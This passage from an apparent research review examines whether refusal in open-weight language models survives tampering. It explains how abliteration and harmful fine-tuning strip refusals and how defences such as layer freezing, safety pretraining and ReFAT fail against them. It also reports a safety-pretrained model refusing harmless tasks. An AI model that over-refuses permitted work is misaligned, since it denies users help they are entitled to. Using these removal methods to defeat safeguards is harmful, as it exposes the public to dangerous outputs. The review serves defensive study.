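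To find out why Llama differed, the paper used activation patching, copying internal states from one run of a model into another to see how its behaviour changes. Using pairs of closely matched requests, it copied only the part of the state that lay along directions for moral content. In OLMo, this reproduced 66% of the effect that copying the full state had on moral judgement, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. In Llama, the figures were 79% and 85%. Llama's refusals therefore seem to draw on much of the same information as its moral judgements, whereas OLMo's depend on a narrower signal of harm. The OLMo figures come from 42 pairs, too few to establish the size of the gap with confidence.

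Of the three models, Llama best fits the view that refusal is spread out, because the edit left many of its refusals in place and also damaged its judgement. But the edit changed only one layer, so the remaining refusals may be another case of incomplete removal. Arditi and colleagues cut refusals in the earlier Llama 3 8B to 1%.

OLMo fits the thin-layer view. Its directions for moral content formed during pretraining, and post-training rotated them by about 40 degrees. Its refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the base model's corresponding direction, so post-training must have built most of it. OLMo and Qwen refused nothing after the edit, whereas the stronger form of the pretraining view predicts that some link between harm and refusal survives. Some base models do refuse, so decensoring can evidently break a link that formed in pretraining while leaving the model able to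 recognise harm.

### Signals for particular kinds of harm

A harmful request may carry a signal for its specific kind of harm as well as one for harm in general. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, separated the two signals in Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of nearly the same form and topic, in 11 categories. They then subtracted the general harm direction's component from each category's harm direction, just as abliteration subtracts the refusal direction from an internal state. This left a category-specific direction at a right angle to general harm. They added that direction to the model's internal states on harmless requests and tested separately whether the model called the requests harmful and whether it refused them.

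The signals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects on judgements of harm in all three models. Ranking the 11 categories by their effect on these judgements gave a very similar order in each model, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97, where 1 means the same order. The rankings for refusal were less similar, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen, the signal for hate raised the share of harmless requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but caused only 1.0% to be refused. The signal for illegal activity raised the share judged harmful by 5.1 points and caused 7.1% to be refused. These refusal rates represent roughly one and seven requests out of about 100, so the difference in refusals is much less certain than the difference in judgements of harm.

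The categories with the strongest signals overlap with those in which the abliterated GLM-5.3-Flash kept the most refusals: violence, sexual content and hate. Category-specific signals might keep triggering refusals after an edit has removed what the categories share. Park and colleagues also found that adding one of these signals at one layer usually strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, even though the two signals were perpendicular at the layer where they added it. Removing the general harm signal from one layer might therefore not keep it out of later layers.

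Two results weaken this explanation. Qwen's signal for hate caused hardly any refusals, however harmful it made requests seem. The edits that Shi and colleagues fitted to violence, sexual content and hate should have captured much of what is specific to those subjects, but at least a fifth of the requests were still refused. Nobody has yet looked for these signals in GLM-5.3-Flash and removed them.

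### Where the original model's states bring refusal back

If harmful fine-tuning leaves recognition largely intact, it must prevent refusal somewhere between recognition and the reply. *Refusal Localizes* used activation patching to locate this change. The researchers ran the original and attacked models on the same text, one token at a time. At a single layer, they replaced the attacked model's entire state with the original's, then let the attacked model's later layers run from there. They repeated this at different layers and counted refusals.

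Refusal returned abruptly as patching moved deeper into the network. In Llama, patching a layer just before the middle restored refusal to at most 5%, but patching three layers deeper raised it to 77–91%, close to the original 92–96%. The transition depth is the first measured layer at which patching restored at least half of the possible refusals. After training on 100 harmful examples, it ranged from roughly 47% to 81% of the way through the six networks. Copying in the original model's state from a harmless request restored almost no refusals, so the recovery depended on what the copied state contained.

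The number of directions needed to restore refusal varied by model. In OLMo-2-13B, copying only the strongest direction of difference between the two models recovered 89% to 100% as many refusals as copying the full state, but in Llama it recovered at most 39% as many. This supports the view that refusal is spread over several directions in some models, though the result is about repairing fine-tuning damage, not about the refusals that survive abliteration.

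### Freezing the damaged layers

Since the attacked model's later layers could still refuse when they received an undamaged state, the important damage seemed to lie at or below the transition depth. The obvious defence is to stop fine-tuning from changing those layers, which a company can do if it runs the training itself. The researchers froze every layer up to the transition depth, 18 of 32 in Llama, and repeated the attack on the layers that remained. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. The table gives Llama's refusal rates over three training runs:

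| Training data | Nothing frozen | Layers up to the transition frozen | Same number frozen at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful examples | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0% | 0–1% | 0% |
| 100 examples, 5% of them harmful | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 100 examples, 15% harmful | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 100 examples, 35% harmful | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

Freezing would help a company whose customer had accidentally included a few harmful examples. In the mixed data with 5% harmful examples, Llama kept most of its refusals and still learned the customer's task. An attacker can defeat the defence by adding more harmful examples. With 100 harmful examples, it failed on all six models, and refusal was no higher than 4%.

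When the researchers patched the attacked models again, the transition in Llama had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28, far above the frozen layers. In the other five models, it also moved above them, usually by two to five layers. The training had stopped refusals in another way, by changing layers that did not have to be damaged in the original attack.

Freezing did preserve some safe behaviour that the refusal rate does not measure. Across the six models, the share of replies that did not openly refuse but that a judge rated safe rose from 7% to 30%. Two-thirds of these contained a legal or ethical warning, and many just restated the request and commented on it. Like the deflections that Khindkar and Povarova found, these replies gave the user little or no help. The reduction in harmful replies varied widely by model. The judge still rated 89–92% of Llama's replies unsafe, compared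 with 23–63% of OLMo-2-13B's.

Freezing much more of the network preserved refusals in some models. When only the last layer could change, the two OLMo-2 models still refused 66–96% of harmful requests, but the other four refused at most 13%.

### Finding a behaviour and defending it

Patching correctly identified a place where restoring the original state brought refusal back, but protecting that place did not preserve refusal. Patching shows which states are enough to produce a refusal in a model after one particular attack, whereas a defence has to block every change that would remove refusal, including changes that the first attack did not require.

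*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that knowing where a standard method locates a fact in a model does not help in choosing the best layer to edit to replace that fact. For refusal, the best-known localisation claim comes from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, which identified a few consecutive middle layers as crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. It proposed freezing these layers during further training as a defence, and this worked when the training data contained ordinary instructions or hidden triggers. But when *Refusal Localizes* trained four of the same models directly on harmful examples with those layers frozen, refusal was no more than 19%, and freezing equally many layers elsewhere worked just as well.

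Even finding a stable region is difficult. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the published safety layers. They also tested three methods that identify smaller parts of a model, running each with ten different sets of harmful requests. To measure overlap, they divided the number of components common to all ten results by the number found in any, so identical results would score 1. Most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72, and they fell sharply once the researchers excluded components that also mattered for harmless requests.

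These scores don't rule out a stable core, because a component counts as shared only if it appears in all ten results. Suppose each result contained the same 1,000 components and 100 others found in no other result. The score would be 1,000/2,000 = 0.5, although any two results would share 1,000 of their combined 1,200 components, or 83%. But a defender who froze the components from one result would still miss some of those found with another set of requests.

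Repairing a model after an attack faces the same difficulty. Fine-tuning's changes to a model's weights can be split into components ranked by size. *Refusal Localizes* removed the two largest and restored refusal to 76–100% in four models after short attacks, whereas removing two random components never restored more than 26%. After longer training on harmful examples, the same repair restored only about a third of Llama's original refusals. It restored none after an attack that the researchers designed to spread its changes over more components.

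## Does safety taught during pretraining withstand removal?

Freezing a model's layers, or repairing them after an attack, preserves refusals only against fairly weak attacks. Developers can also intervene much earlier, by changing the pretraining text. Some ordinary base models already refuse harmful requests, and choosing the text with safety in mind could presumably make them refuse more. If decensoring mostly removes the effects of post-training, a model pretrained this way would still refuse afterward.

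### Changing the pretraining text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried this with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. Classifiers scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5, and the researchers pretrained versions of the model on text they had treated in different ways:

- Filtering keeps only pages with a score of 0.
- Rewriting turns pages with scores of 1 to 3 into cautionary or educational text. In one example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racist violence to a child.
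- Refusal dialogues replace the worst pages, those with scores of 4 or 5. One person asks for something harmful, and the other declines and explains why. The researchers also turned these dialogues into articles on ethics, which they call moral education.
- Tagging inserts a special warning token at random points in harmful text. When the finished model writes, a procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to that token.

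All the versions then went through instruction tuning that included refusals, and afterwards hardly any of them answered harmful requests. Differences appeared only after the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Untreated web text | 38.8% |
| Safe pages only | 43.8% |
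| Safe and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education too | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags too | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. According to Maini and colleagues, this is because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The tags seem to help most, but *Safety Pretraining* pairs them with SafeBeam, and *Beyond Safe Data* describes them as much less effective without it. Anyone with the weights can generate text without SafeBeam, so 20.0% is probably a better guide to how an open-weight model would behave.

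The timing of the treatment also matters. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, again found that base models pretrained only on safe text were the least safe. With ordinary text generation, the models that best withstood mathematics training were trained only on safe text for the first fifth of pretraining and on treated text after that. Introducing treated text from the start made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart in the model's internal states, but did not produce the most durable refusals.

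Mathematics training weakens refusals only by accident, so none of these results shows what happens when someone sets out to remove them.

### Abliterating the safety-pretrained models

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested deliberate removal on six of Maini and colleagues' models, all instruction-tuned, and on four ordinary chat models for comparison. They gave the original and abliterated versions of all ten models the same 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, and GPT-5 labelled the 2,000 replies as refusals or not. Two people also labelled 200 of the replies and agreed with each other on 195. GPT-5's refusal counts closely matched theirs, with a correlation of about 0.98.

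| Model | Refusals of harmful requests after abliteration |
|---|---|
| Full recipe (safe and rewritten pages, refusals, tags) | Still refused most; smallest loss of the six |
| Safe and rewritten pages, tags | Small loss |
| Safe and rewritten pages, refusals | Moderate loss |
| Safe and rewritten pages | Large loss, from the highest starting point of the six |
| Safe pages only | Clear loss |
| Untreated web text | Clear loss |
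| SmolLM2 1.7B (ordinary chat model) | Sharp loss |
| Llama 3.3 70B (ordinary chat model) | Largest loss of the four ordinary models |
| GLM-4 9B (ordinary chat model) | Clear loss |
| Qwen3 14B (ordinary chat model) | No loss |

Refusals of harmless requests stayed low throughout, so the full-recipe model did not score well by refusing everything. Agnihotri and colleagues concluded that combining several treatments spreads safety across many of a model's internal features, which makes it harder to remove by targeting a single direction. This would fit the view that refusal is distributed, but they inferred the spread from the refusals that survived and did not measure it.

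They also concluded that training on refusals alone is especially fragile, but none of the six models was trained that way, so this conclusion wasn't tested on them. The only two trained on refusal dialogues were also trained on rewritten pages, and adding the dialogues to rewritten pages reduced the loss.

### Whether the removal was strong enough

Qwen3, an ordinary chat model, lost even fewer refusals than the model designed for safety, which is a reason to doubt that the full recipe resists removal. Qwen3 14B may be unusually hard to edit in this way, since Hadetskyi and colleagues' partial edit hardly affected it either. But this resistance doesn't extend to the whole Qwen family, because a public abliterated release of the newer Qwen3.8 refused hardly any of Young's test requests.

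The edit may have been at fault. The usual method computes the refusal direction as the difference between the average states on harmful and harmless requests. Agnihotri and colleagues report that they instead subtracted each group's own average from its states, pooled the results, and took the direction along which the pooled states varied most. Subtracting the averages removes the difference that the usual method relies on.

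An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose two harmful requests produce the states (9, 4) and (9, −4), and two harmless ones produce (1, 4) and (1, −4). The averages are (9, 0) and (1, 0), so the usual refusal direction is (1, 0). Subtracting each group's average turns both pairs into (0, 4) and (0, −4), so all the remaining variation lies along (0, 1), at a right angle to the refusal direction. Removing (0, 1) would leave the first entry at 9 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, so the model could still tell them apart.

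In practice, the edit did reduce refusals in most of the ten models. Either the direction it removed usually overlapped with refusal, or the researchers' code differs from their description. The overlap could easily vary from model to model, so the full-recipe model may have kept its refusals because the removed direction happened to overlap little with refusal in that model.

The samples were also small. If a model truly refuses 80% of harmful requests, a test of 50 requests will usually show a refusal rate between about 69% and 91%. Agnihotri and colleagues edited each model once and gave no margins of error. The large losses are therefore probably real, but the ranking of the better-performing models is uncertain. The names of the published model files also suggest that the full-recipe model went through a later version of instruction tuning than the other five. If so, pretraining was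 not the only difference between them.

A stronger test would apply several removal methods to each model, including Young's optimisation-based edit, which needs no refusal direction. It would put the same effort into editing every model, repeat each edit, and count refusals on several hundred requests not used in the editing. The most useful comparison would be between the model trained with the full recipe and the version pretrained on untreated text, which has the same size and design. If the full-recipe model still refused many more requests after editing, there would be good reason to credit its pretraining.

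### Harmful fine-tuning of the same models

Safety pretraining did much worse when other researchers tried harmful fine-tuning on some of these models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained the filtered model and the untreated one on 3,900 examples. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant on average across several variants, and it was considerably easier to mislead with prompts containing examples of compliance.

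*Beyond Safe Data* tested SafeLM, the full-recipe model that Maini and colleagues released, and an ordinary safety-trained model of the same size. Before any attack, SafeLM answered almost no direct harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on harmful data, mixed with 30 examples from each model's own post-training to help it stay safe. Afterward, both models complied with more than 75% of the requests. SafeBeam lowered SafeLM's compliance rate, but it remained above 60%.

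This is strong evidence against the idea that teaching refusal during pretraining makes it impossible to remove. The model trained with the full recipe may have withstood one abliteration, but a modest amount of retraining removed most of its refusals.

### Safety reflections

*Beyond Safe Data*, published in June 2026, proposes teaching the model to check its own writing. The researchers split pretraining documents into segments of around 100 words and added a short reflection after each one. The reflection labels the segment safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, names the kind of harm. The text ends immediately after an unsafe label, so the model learns to stop writing there.

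In a test that asks base models to continue harmful text, reflections alone lowered the attack success rate from 9.89% to 2.92%. The rate fell to its lowest, 1.01%, only when each reflection also included a hint about what should come next. The ordinary model's 9.89% was already low, perhaps because its pretraining text came from a collection filtered for quality and safety.

The researchers then also added reflections to post-training and fine-tuned the resulting chat model under two conditions. In one, a company controls the process, so it can mix a few safety examples into a customer's data and make every reply begin with a reflection. In the other, the user controls everything, as with an open-weight model.

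| Fine-tuning data | Harmful requests answered, company in control | Harmful requests answered, user in control |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (mathematics) | 0.00% | 20.75% |
| Harmful | 7.00% | 79.50% |

When the user was in control, harmful fine-tuning defeated this method about as thoroughly as it defeated SafeLM. Even with hints, the model went from answering no harmful requests to answering 33.5% after training on mathematics alone. When the fine-tuning data contains no reflections, the model gradually stops producing them and loses the protection they provided.

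When a company controlled the process, harmful fine-tuning quickly erased reflections that a model had learned only in post-training, but those it had also learned in pretraining lasted longer. *Beyond Safe Data* did not test abliteration, and it describes open-source fine-tuning as an unsolved problem for its method.

### Refusing too much

Safety pretraining can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that SafeLM declined to write a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, replying that this would be culturally inappropriate. It also refused to write an advertisement for nappies, replying that it would not help promote children's products. On 300 ordinary requests, a judge rated 88.7% of SafeLM's replies as helpful, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 96.0% for the model trained with reflections.

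SafeLM also scored much lower than the ordinary model on a test of following precise instructions (13% versus 27%). *Beyond Safe Data* attributes this gap to over-refusal as well, but the two models had different instruction tuning, which could account for much of it.

Maini and colleagues found no such drawback in their own test, which used 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model may have learned to handle alarming words well and still misjudge an unusual but innocent task, such as the Shakespearean travel plan.

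### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

A developer can also try to ensure that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. Decensoring can make a model answer questions it would have refused, but it does not supply facts the model never learned. If a model knows nothing about making a weapon, abliteration might make it attempt an answer, but the answer would be vague or wrong. Counting refusals would then make the safeguard look like a complete failure, even though the user had gained little.

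O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach on knowledge related to biological threats. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents containing terms from a specialised list. The stricter of their two filters removed 8% to 9% of documents. The other used a classifier to check some of the flagged documents and restored those classified as harmless.

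The models answered multiple-choice questions from a public set about relevant but fairly harmless biology, excluding those that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 43% right and the filtered models about 34%, while guessing would get 25%. When the models had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering hardly reduced their general knowledge.

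The researchers then trained the filtered models on scientific papers about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models still resisted learning the material, and were more than ten times as durable as models protected by the best post-training methods tested. Most earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the post-training methods.

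The whole 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run it could probably run a longer one. They think the main obstacle would be finding good training data. The public biology test belongs to a larger set of tests and datasets that cost over $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues suggest good training data alone might cost tens of thousands of dollars, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to collect.

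### Why filtering works better for knowledge than for refusal

Filtering made Maini and colleagues' model slightly less safe but gave O'Brien and colleagues' models a fairly durable safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the filters were meant to prevent different things. Specialised facts appear in a small share of documents, and a model can't state them correctly without having learned them. Willingness to comply with a harmful request is a general tendency that needs no particular fact, so a model can learn it from almost any text in which people do as they are asked.

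A model may also need some familiarity with harm to refuse it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed either whole medical documents or only the medical words and phrases within documents, then trained the resulting models to refuse medical questions but answer others.

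The model trained without medical words and phrases refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and it still answered ordinary ones. The model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A model therefore doesn't always need to know a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only has to detect unfamiliar words. Detecting them would not help with a threat or an insult, which can consist entirely of common words. It also gives only coarse control over refusals, because the filtered models were poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another.

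### How much training restores the knowledge

Estimates of how long filtering withstands further training depend heavily on how researchers measure recovery. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, recovery took 13 times as many tokens after filtering out medical words and phrases as it did after unlearning, which was applied after pretraining. Filtering out whole documents made recovery take only 1.5 times as many tokens as unlearning, far less than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*.

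In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen document filtering and measured the result in a similar way. Throughout pretraining, they regularly interrupted normal training with a step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At about one billion parameters, a model with filtering alone caught up with an unfiltered one after training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers. A model that also had the extra steps needed 2.09 million. This advantage grew with model size, from 3 times as many tokens for the smallest model to 20 times as many for the largest.

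These figures are much smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests differ. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, without learning enough to answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi saw signs of this when they continued the attack long after the suppressed model had caught up at predicting medical papers. It still did worse on medical exam questions than the model with filtering alone. Even so, 2 million tokens is a small amount of text for anyone with access to the right papers.

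### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from biology abstracts and tested models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A user who connects such a model to a search tool could therefore supply much of what the filter removed, although the same user could read the search results directly.

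Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal states on harmful material, did stop models from using the abstracts. Circuit breaking and filtering together resisted several attacks better than either did alone. But all the defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts.

A model may also work out dangerous answers from harmless text. *Beyond Safe Data* demonstrates this with a small model and a set of invented drugs. The pretraining text described each drug's effects, including harmful ones, but never answered the reverse question of which drug would cause a given harm. The model was then trained to refuse that question, but after further fine-tuning on harmless examples, it answered correctly 43% of the time.

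Removing every mention of harmful effects brought this close to zero, but the model's accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%, partly because it could no longer warn about side effects.

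## What surviving refusals imply for tamper resistance

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights must build in any protection before release, because nobody can enforce a safeguard afterwards. The three explanations of leftover refusals point to different ways to do this. If refusal is a thin layer that mainly sets the opening words of a reply, the developer should train the model on longer and more varied refusals. If refusals survive because they are spread over many directions and layers, the developer should spread them further, so that no single edit reaches them all. If refusal originates in pretraining, the developer should change the pretraining text.

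Changing the pretraining text has had mixed results. Refusals taught during pretraining largely survived one abliteration test but not harmful fine-tuning. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the text worked better. Researchers have tested the other two recommendations mostly by giving finished chat models extra training to help them withstand abliteration.

### Refusals that begin with an explanation

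Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that abliteration works because ordinary refusals are short and nearly identical. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each one starts with a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses, then gives an ethical reason. They fine-tuned three chat models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary exchanges, and abliterated both the original and the retrained models, computing new directions for each. The table gives refusal rates on 550 harmful questions:

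| Model | Original, before → after abliteration | Retrained, before → after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100% → 21% | 100% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93% → 15% | 100% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% → 14% | 100% → 97% |

The thin-layer view predicts some protection, because an overview of the topic opens differently for each request, and Labunets found that varied openings make removing one direction less effective. But the protection here is much greater than in Labunets's experiment. This may be because the retrained models start refusing only after they finish the overview. Abliteration usually compares internal states just before the reply starts, when these models are about to describe a topic, so the direction it finds may have little to do with refusing.

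Abu Shairah and colleagues think instead that longer refusals spread the safety signal over more directions. As evidence, they measured the distance between a model's average states on harmful and harmless requests. Abliteration reduced this distance by 28.7 in the original Llama but only 13.7 in the retrained one. However, the original started with a much larger distance, and after abliteration its distance was still larger, at 83.3 compared with 61.0. Yet the original then refused only 21% of the questions, while the retrained model refused 93%. So, at least in Llama, the distance left after abliteration doesn't explain how often a model still refuses.

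The scoring may also overstate how well the method works. A judge labeled replies safe or unsafe, and the safe ones counted as refusals. A reply that gave only the neutral overview could count as a refusal, and so could nonsense. After abliteration, about 11% of the retrained Llama's replies were incoherent, while all of the original's were coherent. Abliteration also lowered the retrained Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 46.4% to 41.8%. This damage is a modest deterrent, because it makes the model less useful to whoever edited it.

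The main experiments cover only abliteration with a single direction, on models with at most seven billion parameters. They leave open whether longer refusals would survive other edits or harmful fine-tuning.

### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

A more direct approach is to remove the refusal direction during training and still require the model to refuse, so that it has to learn another way to refuse. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) introduced one such method, ReFAT. The direction can move as the model learns, so ReFAT remeasures it every four training steps.

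*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) proposes DeepRefusal, which measures the refusal direction only once, before training, and then removes it at random during training. The researchers tried updating the direction, but the new versions were unstable and often failed to switch refusal on and off. They concluded that a fixed direction was enough to improve safety.

A model trained to keep refusing with one fixed direction removed can still comply when the direction is recomputed after training. In an invented example, a model has two directions at right angles and refuses when the components along them total more than 4. Harmless requests produce the state (0, 0) and harmful ones (6, 1), so removing the first direction leaves a total of 1 and the model complies. Training with the first direction removed might raise the second component until harmful requests produce (6, 6). Removing the first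 direction then leaves 6, and the model still refuses. But the difference between the average harmful and harmless states now lies midway between the two directions, and removing that new direction leaves (0, 0), so the model complies again.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, make this objection to ReFAT, DeepRefusal and similar methods. They point out that harmful and harmless requests still produce clearly different internal states in the defended models, so an editor can find a new direction. According to their survey, researchers had tested each earlier defence against at most one form of abliteration, on at most five models. So the original papers on extended refusals, ReFAT and DeepRefusal don't show that any of these defences holds against a second form.

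INSEP tries to remove the difference that abliteration measures. For each request, it takes the component of the internal state along the current refusal direction, and training reduces

d = (mean for harmful − mean for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

If the two means are 8 apart and each variance is 2, d is 64/4 = 16. If training brings the means to 1 apart, d falls to 0.25 and the two groups mostly overlap. Shrinking every state by the same factor would not lower d, because the numerator and denominator would shrink equally. Removing all information about harm from the states would lower d, but the model would then stop refusing. INSEP therefore also trains the model to keep refusing the harmful requests it refused before and to keep answering the harmless ones.

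Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences, including ReFAT, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used four attacks that edit the weights and one that supplies the start of a compliant reply. INSEP had the best average on a score that combines harm and reply quality, so a model could not score well just by producing nonsense. This is much broader evidence than in the earlier papers, but the comparison did not include extended refusals or DeepRefusal.

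It also left out harmful fine-tuning, which Brugere and colleagues treat as a separate threat. Someone who has the weights can use either method, so a defence against abliteration alone protects little. The probe-trained Llama model described earlier withstood abliteration but lost its safety when fine-tuned on harmless conversations.

### Nine kinds of tampering

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a successor to SafeTuneBed, is the broadest test of such defences against fine-tuning. It covers 21 open-weight base and post-trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to eight billion parameters. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers trained to resist attacks, including one trained with ReFAT.

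The nine kinds of tampering do not include abliteration. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, to imitate a user who weakens refusals by accident. Six fine-tune it on harmful examples. These six differ in the language or framing of the examples, or in how much of the network the training changes. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's internal representation of the prompt.

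For each fine-tuning attack on each model, the researchers searched through 40 versions and kept the most harmful one that lost no more than a tenth of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A judge scored replies from 0 to 1 on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. The limit on lost ability matters because an attack can damage a model so badly that it agrees to every request but gives useless answers. Without the limit, one form of fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

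At least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 in every model. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller set of tests. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

ReFAT did not make refusals survive these attacks. After the malicious attacks, undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct still refused about 10% of harmful requests on average, and the versions trained with ReFAT and with three other defences refused about 9% to 13%. Learning to refuse without the refusal direction evidently gave the model little protection against training that could change anything else in the model.

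The fifth defended model did better. Its developers had used TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training, and it still refused 38% of harmful requests. However, it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model and about 10% for guessing. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but more lenient marking raised the score only to 24%.

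Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to Llama-3-8B, its post-trained version and Qwen3-8B. Four left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on both post-trained models. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on the post-trained Llama but had no effect on the other two models. The other two defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9%, no better than guessing, and attacks still made those models harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning on the data used for CTRL did similar damage, so the training data or settings may have caused it.

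Some of these defences had been designed for weaker attacks, with less training and few harmful examples. Once tuned against such an attack, one of them, Booster, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. A full-strength attack still raised harmfulness to at least 0.82, with or without the tuning. Booster may help a company that limits how customers can fine-tune a model, but anyone who has the weights can train for longer.

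### Why post-training helped Qwen3 but not Llama-3

Hossain and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. The table gives average harmfulness after the malicious attacks, as scored by a small model trained for the purpose. A second scoring method showed the same pattern:

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.74 |
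| Llama-3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |

After tampering, post-trained Llama-3 models were more harmful than their base versions, while post-trained Qwen3 models were less harmful than theirs. None of the three views, in its simple form, predicts this split. If post-training adds only a thin layer of refusal that tampering removes, both versions should end up about equally harmful. If post-training builds safeguards into much of the network, the post-trained version should resist tampering better in both families. If the surviving refusals come from pretraining, both versions share them, and neither should have an advantage.

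Much of the difference comes from the quality of the answers rather than from how often the models refuse. The second scoring method rates refusal, specificity and convincingness separately. At eight billion parameters, both versions of Llama-3 refused 10% of requests after tampering, and the two versions of Qwen3 refused 10% and 11%. The post-trained Llama-3 scored higher mainly because its answers were slightly more specific and convincing, while the post-trained Qwen3 scored lower mainly because its answers were slightly less so.

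Post-training had taught Llama to answer questions well, and tampering left that skill in place. The base models often didn't answer. Nine of the ten replies the researchers read from the untampered 1-billion-parameter Llama base model just continued the user's text.

The thin-layer view predicts the equal refusal rates at eight billion parameters, but the smaller models don't fit it as well. After tampering, the smallest Llama-3 refused 20% of requests in its base version and 12% in its post-trained version, while the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 refused 9% in its base version and 15% in its post-trained version. These gaps are small, and each attack's figure comes from the single most harmful version that the search found, so chance may explain part of them. The gaps also run in opposite directions, so they give developers no general reason to expect post-training to make refusals harder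 or easier to remove.

A small model can also score low on harmfulness because it is less able, and so look more resistant than it is. The smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 by the second method and the largest scored 0.84. They refused at similar rates, but the smaller model gave worse answers.

### Defences that need control of the training

Defences against harmful fine-tuning work much better when the defender runs the training. Freezing a model's layers was one such defence, though it failed when the data contained enough harmful examples. Two newer methods train on every submitted example but limit the effect on refusal.

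Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, first tested whether protecting the opening of a reply is enough. They fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful data, then estimated the probability that it would open its reply with a refusal for each of 110 harmful requests. The probability was at least 90% for 32 requests, but the model went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them. After harmful fine-tuning, a model can evidently start to refuse and then help anyway, which is a problem for defences that protect only the first few tokens.

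Their defence, SafeHold, is for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. The company picks eight harmful requests and one standard refusal in advance. At every training step, SafeHold keeps the model's predictions for the first token of its replies to those requests close to the original model's, and trains the model to produce the whole refusal. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models with three to eight billion parameters on entirely harmful data and gave them requests for malicious code. The table shows the average share of requests that succeeded:

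| What the company protects | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% |
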